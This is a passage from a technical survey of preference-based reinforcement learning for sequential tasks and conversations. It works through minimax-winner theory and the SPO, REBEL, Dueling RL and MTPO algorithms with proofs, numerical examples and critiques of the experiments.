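where $\bar\pi_1$ and $\bar\pi_2$ are lotteries over all the policies that each learner used. Pairing $\bar\pi_1$ with itself at most doubles the bound. So $K = (4\beta/\epsilon)^{1/c}$ episodes, with one comparison in each, bring the duality gap down to $\epsilon$ and the exploitability to $\epsilon/2$.

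With an existing learning algorithm, a task with $S$ states, $A$ actions and horizon $H$ takes at most about $S^2 A H^3/\epsilon^2$ comparisons, ignoring constants and logarithms, where $\epsilon$ is the permitted error. If the state space is too large to list but $d$ known features describe the transitions linearly, the bound is $d^7 H^{14}/\epsilon^7$. Halving $\epsilon$ multiplies the first bound by 4 and the second by 128. Doubling $H$ multiplies them by 8 and by more than 16,000. Real tasks may need far fewer comparisons. Both algorithms are computationally efficient.

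The method relies on final-state preferences in two places. The reward at the end can depend only on the last state and action, and the regret compares each learner with the best memoryless policy. That comparison is fair because only the distribution of final states matters, so some memoryless policy always does as well as any policy that uses history. When the verdict depends on the path, the reward may have to depend on earlier states and actions too, and the best memoryless policy may do worse than one that uses history.

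The output is again a lottery, but for tasks with a finite list of states Wang and colleagues turn it into one memoryless policy. They run the lottery many times, count how often it takes each action in each state at each step, and use those frequencies as the new policy's probabilities. They state that a number of runs proportional to $SA/\epsilon^2$ keeps the duality gap below $2\epsilon$, but their proof requires an error of at most $\epsilon/2H$ per step, which seems to require more runs by a factor of $H^2$. In the rock-paper-scissors example, this procedure would count each choice a third of the time at both steps and return the independent uniform policy. It preserves how often the lottery visits each state but loses the link between the steps.

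### Learning from whole paths

For verdicts on whole trajectories, Wang and colleagues adapt a method called optimistic maximum likelihood. The learner starts with a list of possible transition models and a list of possible preference functions. In each round it does the following:

1. It finds the policy with the highest guaranteed win rate under the most favourable models still on the lists.
2. It finds the opponent that does best against this policy, again under whichever remaining models suit the opponent most.
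3. It runs both policies and asks the rater to compare the two trajectories. It also collects extra trajectories to learn about the environment.
4. It discards every model that explains the data much less well than the best one.

At the end, the algorithm returns a lottery over the policies from step 1. With high probability, it never discards the true models. The optimistic estimate from step 1 is then at least as high as the game's true value, and the estimate from step 2 is no higher than what the policy can guarantee. The gap between the estimates therefore bounds the policy's shortfall, and it can stay large only while the remaining models disagree about the trajectories the learner is collecting. On average, the gap shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of rounds.

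The number of comparisons also depends on the *eluder dimension* of the preference functions, roughly the number of mistakes a learner can make in the worst case before it identifies the right function. If the preferences are unrestricted, the eluder dimension is as large as the number of pairs of trajectories. An agent with two choices at each of 20 steps has about a million possible trajectories and $5.5 \times 10^{11}$ pairs. The guarantee is therefore useful only if the developer knows in advance that raters' preferences have some simpler form.

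The method also covers some tasks where the agent can't see the full state, such as those where the last $m$ observations and actions reveal the current state. The bound then grows with $A^m$. A conversation in which the allergy came up 28 turns ago fits this class only if $m$ is at least 28.

Computing time is another obstacle, because steps 1 and 2 require a search over all policies and all surviving models. Wang and colleagues claim computational efficiency only for the final-state method. For path-dependent verdicts, their conclusion that learning from preferences may be no harder than ordinary reinforcement learning refers to the amount of data. A developer could instead record the full history in the state and use the final-state method, but each history would then count as a separate state in the method's bound.

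### One score for the whole trajectory

A less general approach keeps a reward but attaches it to the whole trajectory. Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021), in *Dueling RL*, assume that a known function $\phi$ describes each trajectory by $d$ features, and that the rater's score is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights $w$:

$$P(\xi \succ \xi') = \sigma\big(\langle \phi(\xi), w\rangle - \langle \phi(\xi'), w\rangle\big).$$

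The features need not be sums over steps. For a conversation, they might include whether the assistant contradicted itself, whether it solved the problem and how many turns it took. In the rock-paper-scissors example, one feature could be 1 for a matched pair and 0 otherwise. With a weight of 2, a matched pair would beat an unmatched one about 88% of the time ($\sigma(2) \approx 0.88$). Because such features can depend on earlier steps, the best policy may need memory, and Pacchiano and colleagues compare their algorithm with the best policy that can see the whole history.

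The algorithm estimates the weights from past comparisons and keeps only the policies that no other policy clearly outscores. It then runs the two remaining policies whose expected features differ most in directions where the weights are still uncertain, and the rater gives a verdict. When the transition probabilities are known, the total shortfall in score after $T$ rounds grows roughly as $d\sqrt{T}$, regardless of the number of states and actions. When they are unknown, the bound also includes terms that grow with the number of states and actions and with the horizon.

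These bounds include a constant that can be very large. It is the inverse of the logistic curve's slope where the curve is flattest, because the rater's choices give little information about the scores when one side nearly always wins. For a score difference of 10, the inverse slope is about 22,000. If scores can grow with the length of the trajectory, the constant may grow exponentially with the horizon. Wang and colleagues note the same problem in their results for reward-based preferences.

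The model gives every trajectory one score, so it can't represent cycles. It can express the rule that matched pairs beat unmatched ones, but not the cycle among the matched pairs. It also leaves out anything that influences the verdict but isn't in the list of features.

Pacchiano and colleagues impose a less obvious restriction by applying the logistic formula to the difference in *expected* scores, whereas the preference game averages the verdicts on individual trajectories. In the earlier example of luck, the expected score was 2 for the bold opening and 1 for the cautious one, so their formula gives the bold opening a win rate of $\sigma(2-1) \approx 73\%$. Averaging the verdicts over pairs of trajectories gives it only 42%. The formula therefore also rules out the cycles in win rates that luck can create when every rater uses the same reward.

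### How raters weigh early, late and extreme moments

How much the path matters in practice depends on how raters combine the turns of a long transcript into one verdict. Suppose three raters agree on the quality of every turn in three conversations, X, Y and Z, but one judges each conversation by its total quality, another by its last turn and the third by its worst turn.

| Conversation | Turn scores | Total | Last turn | Worst turn |
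| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 9, 9, 5 | 23 | 5 | 5 |
| Y | 3, 8, 9 | 20 | 9 | 3 |
| Z | 6, 6, 6 | 18 | 6 | 6 |

The rater who goes by total score ranks the conversations X, Y, Z. The one who goes by the last turn ranks them Y, Z, X, and the one who goes by the worst turn ranks them Z, X, Y. Two of the three raters therefore prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. This is the cycle from Condorcet's paradox, and it occurs even though all three agree on the score of every turn. Judging by the worst turn is also non-Markovian unless the state records the lowest score so far, because improving a turn helps only if that turn was the worst.

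There is little evidence about which of these rules people or model judges follow. In *MUSIC*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) address the related question of what reward models can learn about long conversations from the available data. They observe that widely used preference datasets consist mostly of single-turn pairs, or of longer pairs that differ only in the final turn. Human comparisons of two long conversations are slow and expensive. The Bradley-Terry formula makes the gap in the data worse because it uses only the difference between two rewards. If both conversations share their first four turns, those turns' contribution to the reward cancels, so training on such pairs gives no direct information about how much a bad opening should lower the reward.

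Li and colleagues therefore generate pairs that differ over several turns. They take the opening of an existing conversation and have a language model continue it twice, playing both the user and the assistant, for up to five turns. In one continuation, they alter the user's message at each turn so that the assistant gives a worse reply. They remove the alterations from the transcript and label that continuation as the loser, without asking a person or a judge. They add about 31,000 of these pairs to 73,000 ordinary ones, train a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B on the combined set, and compare it with a baseline trained on the ordinary pairs alone.

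In the test, an assistant wrote 2, 4 or 8 candidate replies at each of three turns, and a reward model chose which to keep. Gemini 1.5 Pro then compared pairs of finished conversations, reading each pair in both orders. It preferred the conversations guided by the new reward model, generally by a wider margin when there were more candidates. This supports the idea that contrasts over several turns help.

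The experiment has some weaknesses, however. Gemini 1.5 Pro also generated the new training pairs and played the user in the test, so the new reward model may have learned preferences specific to Gemini. Both reward models trained for 2,500 steps with batches of 64. If a batch means 64 pairs, the baseline went through its smaller dataset about 2.2 times and the new model about 1.5 times. Li and colleagues suggest fewer than two passes to avoid overfitting, so overfitting in the baseline could explain part of the difference.

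The result also cannot separate the effect of early flaws from that of late ones, because the losing continuation gets worse replies at every turn. The test conversations had only three turns, to fit a limit of 2,048 tokens. A direct test would put one flaw of fixed severity into an early, middle or late turn of a good conversation and measure how often raters still prefer it to the same rival conversation. Varying the severity as well would show whether one severe flaw lowers that rate more than several mild ones.

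## Training a control policy on its win rate against itself

Wang and colleagues' method for final-state preferences trains two learners against each other, but Swamy and colleagues show that one learner is enough. In their algorithm, Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), a single policy produces trajectories, a rater compares them, and each trajectory's reward is its win rate against the others. Using one learner means storing only one policy, which matters for large models, and avoids the instability that is common when two networks train against each other.

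SPO counts a win as 1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0. The average score of $\pi$ against $\pi'$ is then

$$M(\pi, \pi') = 2P(\pi \succ \pi') - 1.$$

Swapping the two policies reverses the sign, so every policy scores 0 against itself.

### Why one learner can replace two

Suppose two learners each choose a lottery over policies in every round. Call the first learner's choice $p_t$ and the second's $q_t$. Both use the same no-regret algorithm, which picks the next lottery on the basis of all the losses so far. They never diverge, for the following reasons:

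1. Both start with the same lottery, so $p_1 = q_1$.
2. Whenever $p_t = q_t$, they face the same losses. A lottery $x$ would cost the first learner $-M(x, q_t)$ and the second $-M(x, p_t)$, and these are equal.
3. The same algorithm with the same losses makes the same next choice, so $p_{t+1} = q_{t+1}$. (If the algorithm uses random numbers, both learners must use the same ones.)

The second learner is therefore a copy of the first, and a single learner can use its own current lottery as the opponent.

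The symmetry also makes the quality of the result easy to bound. Let $\text{Reg}(T)$ be the most by which the learner's total score over $T$ rounds can fall behind that of the best fixed lottery. The learner's own total is zero, because it always plays itself, so

$$\max_x \sum_{t=1}^{T} M(x, p_t) \le \text{Reg}(T).$$

The sum is $T$ times the score of $x$ against $\bar p$, the average of all the lotteries. So no opponent can score more than $\text{Reg}(T)/T$ against $\bar p$. Adding both players' shortfalls gives Swamy and colleagues' version of the theorem, that $\bar p$ is a $2\text{Reg}(T)/T$-approximate minimax winner. On the scale from 0 to 1, its exploitability is at most $\text{Reg}(T)/2T$. For standard algorithms $\text{Reg}(T)$ grows as $\sqrt T$, so quadrupling the number of rounds halves the bound.

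As in the first section, the guarantee covers the average policy, not the last one. Swamy and colleagues suggest using optimistic mirror descent if the last policy needs to converge.

The theorem assumes that the learner sees in each round how every policy would have scored, but a rater normally judges one pair at a time. For a finite list of policies, Swamy and colleagues extend the result to a learner that draws two policies from its lottery and sees only their comparison. The learner divides each result by the probability of having drawn that policy, so a result for a policy drawn one time in a hundred is multiplied by a hundred. This makes the estimates correct on average. The learner must also try every policy occasionally. The error still shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt T$.

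### A reward that moves with the policy

From the point of view of a single trajectory, SPO is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward

$$r_t(\xi) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi' \sim \pi_t}\big[M(\xi, \xi')\big],$$

where $M(\xi, \xi')$ is the score of one trajectory against another. The policy takes a small step towards trajectories with a high reward, and then the rewards change because the opponent has changed.

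In the earlier cycle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two times in three. If the policy picks A 60% of the time and the others 20% each, then C has a reward of 0.13, A has 0 and B has −0.13. As C becomes more common, B's reward rises. The policy's average reward is always zero because it ties with itself, so a developer cannot use the reward to track training progress.

Swamy and colleagues use this to explain why a pairwise preference model may generalise better than a reward model. The preference between two trajectories stays the same throughout training, whereas a fitted reward goes out of date as the policy changes.

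They also give an example in which a fixed reward cannot produce the minimax winner, even with a penalty that keeps the policy random. A beats B 70% of the time, B always beats C, and C always beats A. The minimax winner plays A and B with probability 5/12 each and C with probability 1/6. But B has the highest average win rate, C the next and A the lowest, so a Bradley-Terry model fitted to all pairs equally often ranks them in that order. With a penalty towards the uniform policy, the reward maximiser plays C more often than A, whatever the penalty weight, while the minimax winner does the reverse. (Swamy and colleagues give A and C the same reward in their proof, which is not quite the fitted solution, but the conclusion survives.)

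Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that trains the policy on recorded comparisons through an implicit reward, also fails on this example. For every penalty weight, DPO's training loss is higher for the minimax winner than for the uniform policy, so minimising that loss never produces the minimax winner.

### The guarantee over many steps

A lottery over whole policies is unwieldy when each policy covers many steps. The theoretical version of SPO therefore adjusts the action probabilities separately at each *history*, meaning everything the agent has seen and done so far in the episode:

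$$\pi_{t+1}(a \mid \phi) \propto \pi_t(a \mid \phi)\, \exp\big(\eta\, A_t(\phi, a)\big).$$

Here the *advantage* $A_t(\phi, a)$ is the expected final reward after taking action $a$ at history $\phi$, minus the expected final reward when the action is drawn from the policy. The policy starts uniform. After $T$ rounds the algorithm returns a lottery over the $T$ policies, which draws one at the start of each episode and uses it throughout.

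These local updates suffice because of a standard identity. The difference in expected reward between a fixed rival and the current policy is a sum over the $H$ steps of what the rival's choices would gain at the histories the rival visits. How often the rival visits each history does not change between rounds, so low regret at every history implies low regret overall. With $|\mathcal A|$ actions, the regret at one history is at most $4\sqrt{T \log|\mathcal A|}$. Multiplying by $H$ for the steps, doubling, and dividing by $T$ gives the error of the returned lottery:

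$$8H\sqrt{\frac{\log|\mathcal A|}{T}}.$$

For an agent with two choices at each of 20 steps, this bound is uninformative for the first 4,400 rounds, since the error cannot exceed 2 on this scale anyway. It falls to 0.1 after about 1.8 million rounds, each of which requires exact expected rewards at about a million histories. Doubling the number of steps would quadruple the number of rounds needed, while increasing the number of actions from 2 to 1,000 would multiply it only by ten. The number of actions must be finite, so the bound does not apply directly to SPO's control experiments, in which a simulated robot's joints accept a continuous range of forces.

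A different bound holds when one policy clearly beats all the others. Suppose it beats each of them by at least $\Delta$, and no two of the others are more than $\Delta$ apart. Then Swamy and colleagues bound the error by

$$\frac{1 + 2|\Pi| \ln T}{\Delta T},$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies. The best policy gains on the rest in every round, and the exponential update turns that steadily growing lead into an exponentially small probability for the losers. Almost all of the regret therefore comes from the early rounds.

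The bound with the better dependence on $T$ also has a factor of $|\Pi|$, which is about a million for the agent with 20 binary choices. Even with $\Delta = 1$, this bound takes about 37 million rounds to fall to 1, whereas the other bound takes 18,000. It becomes the smaller of the two only after more than 100 billion rounds.

The paper's introduction states that SPO achieves the fast rate whenever a reward explains the preferences, but the proof does not cover every such case. For example, three policies that always earn rewards of 3, 2 and −5 break the proof's condition under Bradley-Terry, because the best beats the second by only 0.46 while the second beats the third by almost 1. SPO may well be fast in such cases too.

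### From theorem to working algorithm

The version that Swamy and colleagues actually run works as follows:

1. Fill a queue with trajectories from the initial policy.
2. Run the current policy for one episode and compare the new trajectory with every trajectory in the queue.
3. Average the results. This is the new trajectory's reward, which SPO splits equally over its time steps.
4. Give the trajectory and its reward to a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which updates the policy.
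5. Put the new trajectory in the queue in place of the oldest one, and repeat from step 2.

The queue typically holds ten trajectories, so seven wins and three losses give a reward of $(7-3)/10 = 0.4$. This is a rough estimate. For a trajectory that would beat half of the policy's output, the typical error is about 0.3, and reducing it to 0.1 requires a queue of 100. The queue also contains trajectories from slightly older policies, so the comparison is not only with the current policy.

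SPO returns whichever saved policy did best on validation data. This is sensible if one policy is best, but when preferences form a cycle, each saved policy may beat some of the others and lose to some.

SPO samples fresh trajectories, which matters because a policy can make mistakes that the recorded data doesn't cover. Swamy and colleagues give the example of completing the sentence "The ... orbits around the ...". Suppose the recorded comparisons all begin with "Moon" and favour "Earth" over "Sun" for the second blank. A policy that occasionally begins with "Earth" by mistake should then continue with "Sun". No recorded sentence begins with "Earth", so a method that uses only the probabilities of recorded sentences cannot distinguish a policy that recovers this way from a policy that writes "The Earth orbits around the Earth". SPO samples such sentences, so a rater can mark them down.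 Longer tasks give a policy more opportunities to stray from the recorded data.

For dialogue, Swamy and colleagues outline a version without the queue, since trajectories from different prompts are not comparable. The policy produces $k$ trajectories from each prompt, and each is compared with the other $k-1$, so four conversations require six comparisons. People cannot give verdicts after every episode, so they also allow the policy to stay fixed while collecting a batch of pairs. The guarantee still holds if the batch size grows more slowly than $\sqrt T$.

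### Two tests with cyclic preferences

All the experiments use simulated raters, which are formulas applied to the trajectories. In the simplest test, the policy picks one of three options, and the population consists of three groups. Each group prefers one option to another and is indifferent about the other pairs, and the three groups' preferences form a cycle. If the groups make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the population, the minimax winner picks the options with those same probabilities.

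SPO came very close to these probabilities for a range of group sizes. The reported figure is the average choice over all of training, which is the quantity in the theorem, not the behaviour of the final policy. Training ran for 50 million steps with a queue of 1,000. If each step is one choice, that is 50 billion comparisons, which take almost no compute when the rater is a small table.

The second test uses the four-legged Ant robot from the previous section, where each stopping place loses to the "pizza slice" ahead of it. The angle accounts for 70% of the verdict, and distance from the centre, rewarded up to a radius of 10, accounts for the other 30%. Swamy and colleagues found the distance part necessary because a tiny step near the centre changes the angle a lot, and the robot could not control the angle there. There is no exact solution to compare against, but by symmetry a minimax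 winner should spread its stopping places evenly around the circle.

The plots show the robot's position at the end of an episode, with one dot for every 100,000 training steps. Over time the dots trace full circles of radius 10. This again agrees with the theorem about averages, but it also looks like the pursuit around a cycle described in the first section. The plots do not show that any single policy spreads its stopping places around the circle. If a saved policy always stops at nearly the same spot, another policy that stops slightly further around the circle beats it on angle every time.

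The scoring code in the paper's appendix also gives both robots full credit for distance when both end up beyond radius 10, so their scores do not mirror each other as the one-learner argument requires. This probably matters little, because the extra credit only encourages the robot to go past the threshold.

### SPO against a reward model

The remaining tests compare SPO with a reward model on the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated bodies such as a one-legged hopper. The reward model scores each step, and the sum of these scores is the trajectory's reward. It is trained on comparisons of whole trajectories by the Bradley-Terry method and is updated while the policy trains. Both methods use the same learning algorithm and network sizes, so they differ only in how they calculate a trajectory's reward. Swamy and colleagues tried many learning rates and update rules for the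 reward model, which makes it a serious baseline.

In the first comparison, the rater always picks the trajectory with the higher true reward. This should suit a reward model perfectly, since a sum of scores for single steps explains every verdict. Averaged over ten runs, SPO still needed no more steps to learn than the reward model, and on some tasks it needed fewer. When the task was to make the hopper stand, the reward model learned so little from whole-trajectory verdicts that the policy hardly improved. Swamy and colleagues claim in their abstract that SPO learns significantly more efficiently than reward models across the control tasks, but on this test it only matched them on some tasks. Its advantage on the others can't be due to cycles, because this rater's preferences contain none.

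"Efficiently" refers to time spent in the simulator. Episodes in this suite normally last 1,000 steps, so a million steps would produce 1,000 episodes, and comparing each with a queue of ten would take 10,000 judgements. Neither method had a limit on queries to the rater, so the comparison does not show which would do better with a fixed number of human judgements.

The next test flips each verdict with probability $\epsilon$. SPO still learned consistently at $\epsilon = 0.3$. At that rate, two independent raters would disagree $2 \times 0.3 \times 0.7 = 42\%$ of the time, which Swamy and colleagues say is similar to the disagreement in real datasets for language models. On average, SPO's flip rate could be about 0.1 higher than the reward model's before its performance dropped to the same level.

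Random flips are fairly mild noise, however, because they multiply every expected score by $1 - 2\epsilon$, or 0.4 here, and leave the order of the trajectories and the minimax winner unchanged. Real raters probably disagree more about close calls than about obvious ones, and some of their disagreement comes from lasting differences in taste, which would not average out.

The last test uses the limit on late reward from the previous section. If the robot collects more than $r_{\max}$ in the last quarter of the episode, its total becomes $-H$. A robot that collects reward at a steady rate can reach at most $4r_{\max}$ without breaking the limit. To exceed that total, it must collect reward faster in the first three quarters than in the last. Because its policy depends only on the current state, the robot can make this change only if its body is in a different state late in the episode.

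SPO consistently passed $4r_{\max}$, and the reward model never did. This is good evidence that training on a win rate can teach a memoryless policy something that a sum of single-step scores cannot express. It is not evidence for the game in particular, because a reward model that reads the whole trajectory could also represent the limit, and Swamy and colleagues did not test one. They did update their step-by-step reward model throughout, which bears on a rival explanation of such gains, discussed in a later section.

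These experiments used no human raters and no language models. Outside a simulator, the rater would often be a learned preference model, which a policy can learn to exploit. Swamy and colleagues leave reducing that exploitation to future work.

### REBEL and the move to language models

Several later methods apply the same idea to language models with a different update step. Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, turn the update into a regression. The policy writes two responses $y$ and $y'$ to a prompt, and training adjusts the new policy so that

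$$\frac{1}{\eta}\left(\ln\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y)}{\pi_t(y)} - \ln\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y')}{\pi_t(y')}\right) \approx r(y) - r(y').$$

The response with the higher reward in a pair should gain log-probability relative to the other, in proportion to the difference in reward. If this held exactly for every pair, the result would be the mirror-descent update. Comparing two responses cancels that update's normalising constant, which is infeasible to compute over all possible responses. The method also needs no separate network to estimate values.

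Gao and colleagues build on SPO to extend their method to cyclic preferences. With SPO's changing reward in place of $r$, the right-hand side becomes the difference between the two responses' average scores against the current policy. The response with the higher average can be the one that loses a direct comparison. In the example where the policy picks A 60% of the time, C has a reward of 0.13 and B has −0.13. The update therefore favours C over B, even though raters prefer B to C, because C does better against the policy's current responses. Training on a single comparison of B and C would usually favour B.

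The main REBEL experiments use learned rewards, so they test the regression but not the game. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred the output of a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with REBEL to human-written summaries 70.2% of the time, compared with 67.4% for PPO, the standard algorithm for this kind of training. With 6.9 billion parameters, the rates were 78.1% for REBEL and 77.6% for PPO, a difference well within the variation between runs.

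Gao and colleagues note that REBEL also applies to sequences of actions if the environment is deterministic, as it is when the model writes a single response. In a conversation, the user's replies can vary, and the exact update would have to make every winning transcript more likely, including those that won because the user happened to give a helpful reply. The assistant can't control that reply, so the regression can only raise the probability of the assistant's own words in those transcripts, whether or not they helped.

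## Mirror descent over the turns of a conversation

The practical version of SPO splits a trajectory's reward equally over its time steps, so a well-chosen question in a conversation gets the same credit as the greeting before it. Shani and colleagues estimate how often a conversation wins after each possible reply. Their algorithm, Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO), uses these estimates to run mirror descent separately at every turn. The theoretical version of SPO also updates each history separately, but MTPO adds a penalty for leaving the reference policy. With this penalty, Shani and colleagues can prove that the last policy converges, whereas SPO's guarantee covers only the average policy.

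### The penalty, turn by turn

The penalised game has the same form as for single responses:

$$P_\alpha(\pi \succ \pi') = P(\pi \succ \pi') - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(d_\pi, d_\mu) + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(d_{\pi'}, d_\mu),$$

where $d_\pi$ is again the distribution over whole conversations. The penalty weight is now $\alpha$, because $\tau$ has another meaning in MTPO's experiments.

As the second section stated, the divergence between whole conversations is the expected sum of the divergences at each turn. The user's reply probabilities cancel in the ratio of the two policies' trajectory probabilities, which leaves

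$$\log\frac{d_\pi(\xi)}{d_\mu(\xi)} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \log\frac{\pi(a_h \mid s_h)}{\mu(a_h \mid s_h)}.$$

Averaging over conversations generated by $\pi$ gives the divergence between whole conversations on the left and the expected sum on the right.

Suppose the reference policy asks a clarifying question half the time and the trained policy asks 80% of the time, so the divergence at that turn is 0.19. If the trained policy's next reply diverges by 0.5 after a question and not at all after a direct answer, the total divergence is $0.19 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.59$. A change at a later turn adds to the total only when the trained policy reaches that turn. The penalty is therefore a sum of per-turn terms, which MTPO can subtract from the value of each reply.

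### An opponent that starts from the first turn

In the laptop example, a Q-value was the chance that the laptop would end up charging. MTPO replaces this with the chance of winning the comparison, minus the charges still to come:

$$Q_\alpha^{\pi,\pi'}(s_h, a_h) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[P(s_{H+1} \succ \pi') - \alpha\sum_{k=h}^{H}\mathrm{KL}_{s_k}(\pi,\mu)\;\Big|\; s_h, a_h\Big].$$

Here $s_{H+1}$ is the finished transcript, and $P(s_{H+1} \succ \pi')$ is its win rate against the opponent's conversations. $\mathrm{KL}_s(\pi,\mu)$ is the KL divergence between the two policies' distributions over the next reply at state $s$. The assistant gives reply $a_h$ and then follows $\pi$ to the end of the conversation. The KL term for the current turn is the same for every reply, so it does not affect their ranking.

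The learner continues from the current transcript, while the opponent starts a new conversation from the first turn. The opponent starts over because a good policy has to beat rivals whose conversations never pass through the current state, though Shani and colleagues admit that this setup looks strange.

In the earlier cycle of transcripts, the assistant either produces A by answering immediately, or asks a question and finishes with B or C. Suppose the current policy produces A 60% of the time and B and C 20% each. Ignoring the penalty, finishing with C after a question has a Q-value of 0.57 and finishing with B has 0.43, because C beats A, which the opponent produces most often. If the opponent started from the second turn instead of the first, it could finish only with B or C, and the order would wrongly reverse, with 0.58 for B and 0.42 for C, as it did under turn-by-turn comparison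 in the earlier example.

The opponent's fresh start also makes Q-values easier to calculate, because a finished transcript has the same win rate whichever turn the learner continued from. We can then work backwards from the end, calculating each Q-value as the expected value of the next state minus the current turn's penalty.

### Why better replies make a better conversation

MTPO changes the replies at each state separately, but the aim is to win more whole conversations. The *value difference lemma*, which adds the penalty to the identity behind SPO's guarantee, connects the two. Let $\pi$ be the current policy, $\nu$ an alternative to it, and $\pi'$ a fixed opponent. Then

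$$P_\alpha(\nu \succ \pi') - P_\alpha(\pi \succ \pi') = \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\nu}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\Big[\sum_a \big(\nu(a \mid s_h)-\pi(a \mid s_h)\big)\,Q_\alpha^{\pi,\pi'}(s_h,a) - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}_{s_h}(\nu,\mu) + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}_{s_h}(\pi,\mu)\Big].$$

The term in square brackets is the gain from following $\nu$ for one turn and $\pi$ afterwards. Adding up these gains as $\nu$ replaces $\pi$ one turn at a time gives the difference in how well the two policies do against $\pi'$. So if $\nu$ makes a gain at every state, it does better against $\pi'$ over the whole conversation.

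For example, suppose the opponent always answers immediately, so an immediate answer ties. If the assistant asks a question first, it wins 90% of the time when it uses the user's reply well and 10% of the time when it doesn't. The current policy asks half the time and, when it asks, uses the reply well half the time. Asking and answering then both have a Q-value of 0.5 (again without the penalty). An alternative policy that always asks and always uses the reply well wins 90% of the time, a gain of 0.4. The lemma attributes all of this gain to the second turn, because asking is worth no more than answering if the current policy handles the follow-up. The alternative policy always reaches the second turn, but the current policy reaches it only half the time, so weighting by the current policy's visits would incorrectly give a gain of 0.2.

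As the second section described, a policy may stop asking questions before it learns to use the replies well. Tabular MTPO can recover because it also updates the turn after a question, however rarely the policy reaches it. A neural version learns from the conversations it samples, so a policy that has almost stopped asking samples few follow-up turns to learn from.

### The update

In round $t$, MTPO uses the current policy $\pi_t$ both to finish the conversation and as the opponent. Write $Q_t$ for the resulting Q-function. At each state, the new policy is the distribution $\pi$ over replies that maximises

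$$\eta\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q_t(s,a) \;-\; \alpha\eta\,\mathrm{KL}_s(\pi,\mu) \;-\; (1-\alpha\eta)\,\mathrm{KL}_s(\pi,\pi_t).$$

The first term favours replies that lead to wins, the second pulls the policy towards the reference, and the third keeps it close to the current policy. The weights on the two divergences add up to 1, so the expression equals

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\Big[\log\Big(\mu(a \mid s)^{\alpha\eta}\,\pi_t(a \mid s)^{1-\alpha\eta}\,e^{\eta Q_t(s,a)}\Big) - \log\pi(a)\Big].$$

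Up to a constant, this is minus the KL divergence from $\pi$ to a normalised version of the product inside the first logarithm. A KL divergence is smallest when its two distributions are equal, so the solution is

$$\pi_{t+1}(a \mid s) \propto \mu(a \mid s)^{\alpha\eta}\;\pi_t(a \mid s)^{1-\alpha\eta}\;e^{\eta Q_t(s,a)}.$$

*Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* derives the same formula for single responses from the gradient of the game.

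Suppose there are two possible replies, and both $\mu$ and $\pi_t$ give each a probability of 0.5. Their Q-values are 0.7 and 0.3, and $\eta = 1$. The powers of 0.5 cancel, so the first reply's new probability is

$$\frac{e^{0.7}}{e^{0.7}+e^{0.3}} \approx 0.60.$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$ and the same gap between the Q-values, the next update raises the probability of the first reply to 0.68, and it eventually levels off at 0.98. The gap stays the same in a one-turn conversation where the first reply beats the second 90% of the time. In a longer conversation, the gap changes when the opponent or the policy's later turns change.

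At the equilibrium $\pi^*$ the update changes nothing, which requires

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) \propto \mu(a \mid s)\,e^{Q^*(s,a)/\alpha},$$

where $Q^*$ is the Q-function with $\pi^*$ in both roles. The equilibrium therefore never uses a reply that has zero probability under the reference policy, however much raters would like it.

### The guarantee for the last policy

MTPO starts from the reference policy and uses the shrinking step size $\eta_t = 2/(\alpha(t+2))$. Shani and colleagues prove that in every round

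$$\mathrm{KL}(d_{\pi^*}, d_{\pi_t}) \le \frac{32H\bar Q^2}{\alpha^2(t+1)},$$

where $\bar Q$ bounds the size of the Q-values.

The proof begins at a single state. The standard analysis of mirror descent gives

$$\mathrm{KL}_s(\pi^*,\pi_{t+1}) \le (1-\alpha\eta_t)\,\mathrm{KL}_s(\pi^*,\pi_t) + \eta_t\,G_t(s) + 2\eta_t^2B^2.$$

$G_t(s)$ is how much would be lost at $s$, with the penalty included, by following $\pi^*$ instead of $\pi_t$ for one turn. $B$ bounds the size of the terms in the update. $G_t(s)$ can be positive, so the policy may move away from the equilibrium at some states.

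The next step is to average over the states that $\pi^*$ visits and add up the turns. The turn-level divergences then combine into the divergence between whole conversations. By the value difference lemma, the $G_t$ terms add up to

$$P_\alpha(\pi_t \succ \pi_t) - P_\alpha(\pi^* \succ \pi_t).$$

The first of these is 1/2 and the second is at least 1/2, since $\pi^*$ is an equilibrium, so the difference is never positive. This leaves

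$$\mathrm{KL}(d_{\pi^*}, d_{\pi_{t+1}}) \le (1-\alpha\eta_t)\,\mathrm{KL}(d_{\pi^*}, d_{\pi_t}) + 2\eta_t^2HB^2.$$

Apart from the factor $HB^2$, this is the inequality that proved convergence for Nash-MD, and the shrinking step size gives the bound in the same way. The argument works for any equilibrium of the penalised game, and a sequence of policies can't converge to two different limits, so the equilibrium is unique.

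The theorem assumes that the verdict depends only on the final state. As the third section explained, this is always true when the state is the full transcript, but not always when it is a shortened summary.

### What the bound is worth

Take a conversation of ten turns, a penalty weight of 0.1 and a reference policy whose least likely reply has a probability of 0.001. Shani and colleagues bound the Q-values by

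$$\bar Q \le \max\Big\{4\alpha H\log\frac{1}{\mu_{\min}},\; 1\Big\},$$

where $\mu_{\min}$ is the smallest non-zero probability that the reference gives to any reply. Here that is 27.6, so the main bound takes about 24 million iterations to fall below 1. The appendix contains a version 16 times smaller, which takes about 1.5 million.

The second section showed that the equilibrium's divergence from the reference policy is at most $1/(2\alpha)$, which is 5 here. The appendix's bound is above 5 for roughly the first 300,000 iterations, so during that time it guarantees less about the trained policy than is already known about the untrained one. The main bound stays above 5 for nearly 5 million iterations.

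A divergence of 1 is also a weak guarantee. By Pinsker's inequality, it only ensures that an opponent's win rate against the trained policy is within 0.71 of its win rate against the equilibrium. Guaranteeing a difference of at most 0.1 requires a divergence of 0.02, which takes 50 times as many iterations.

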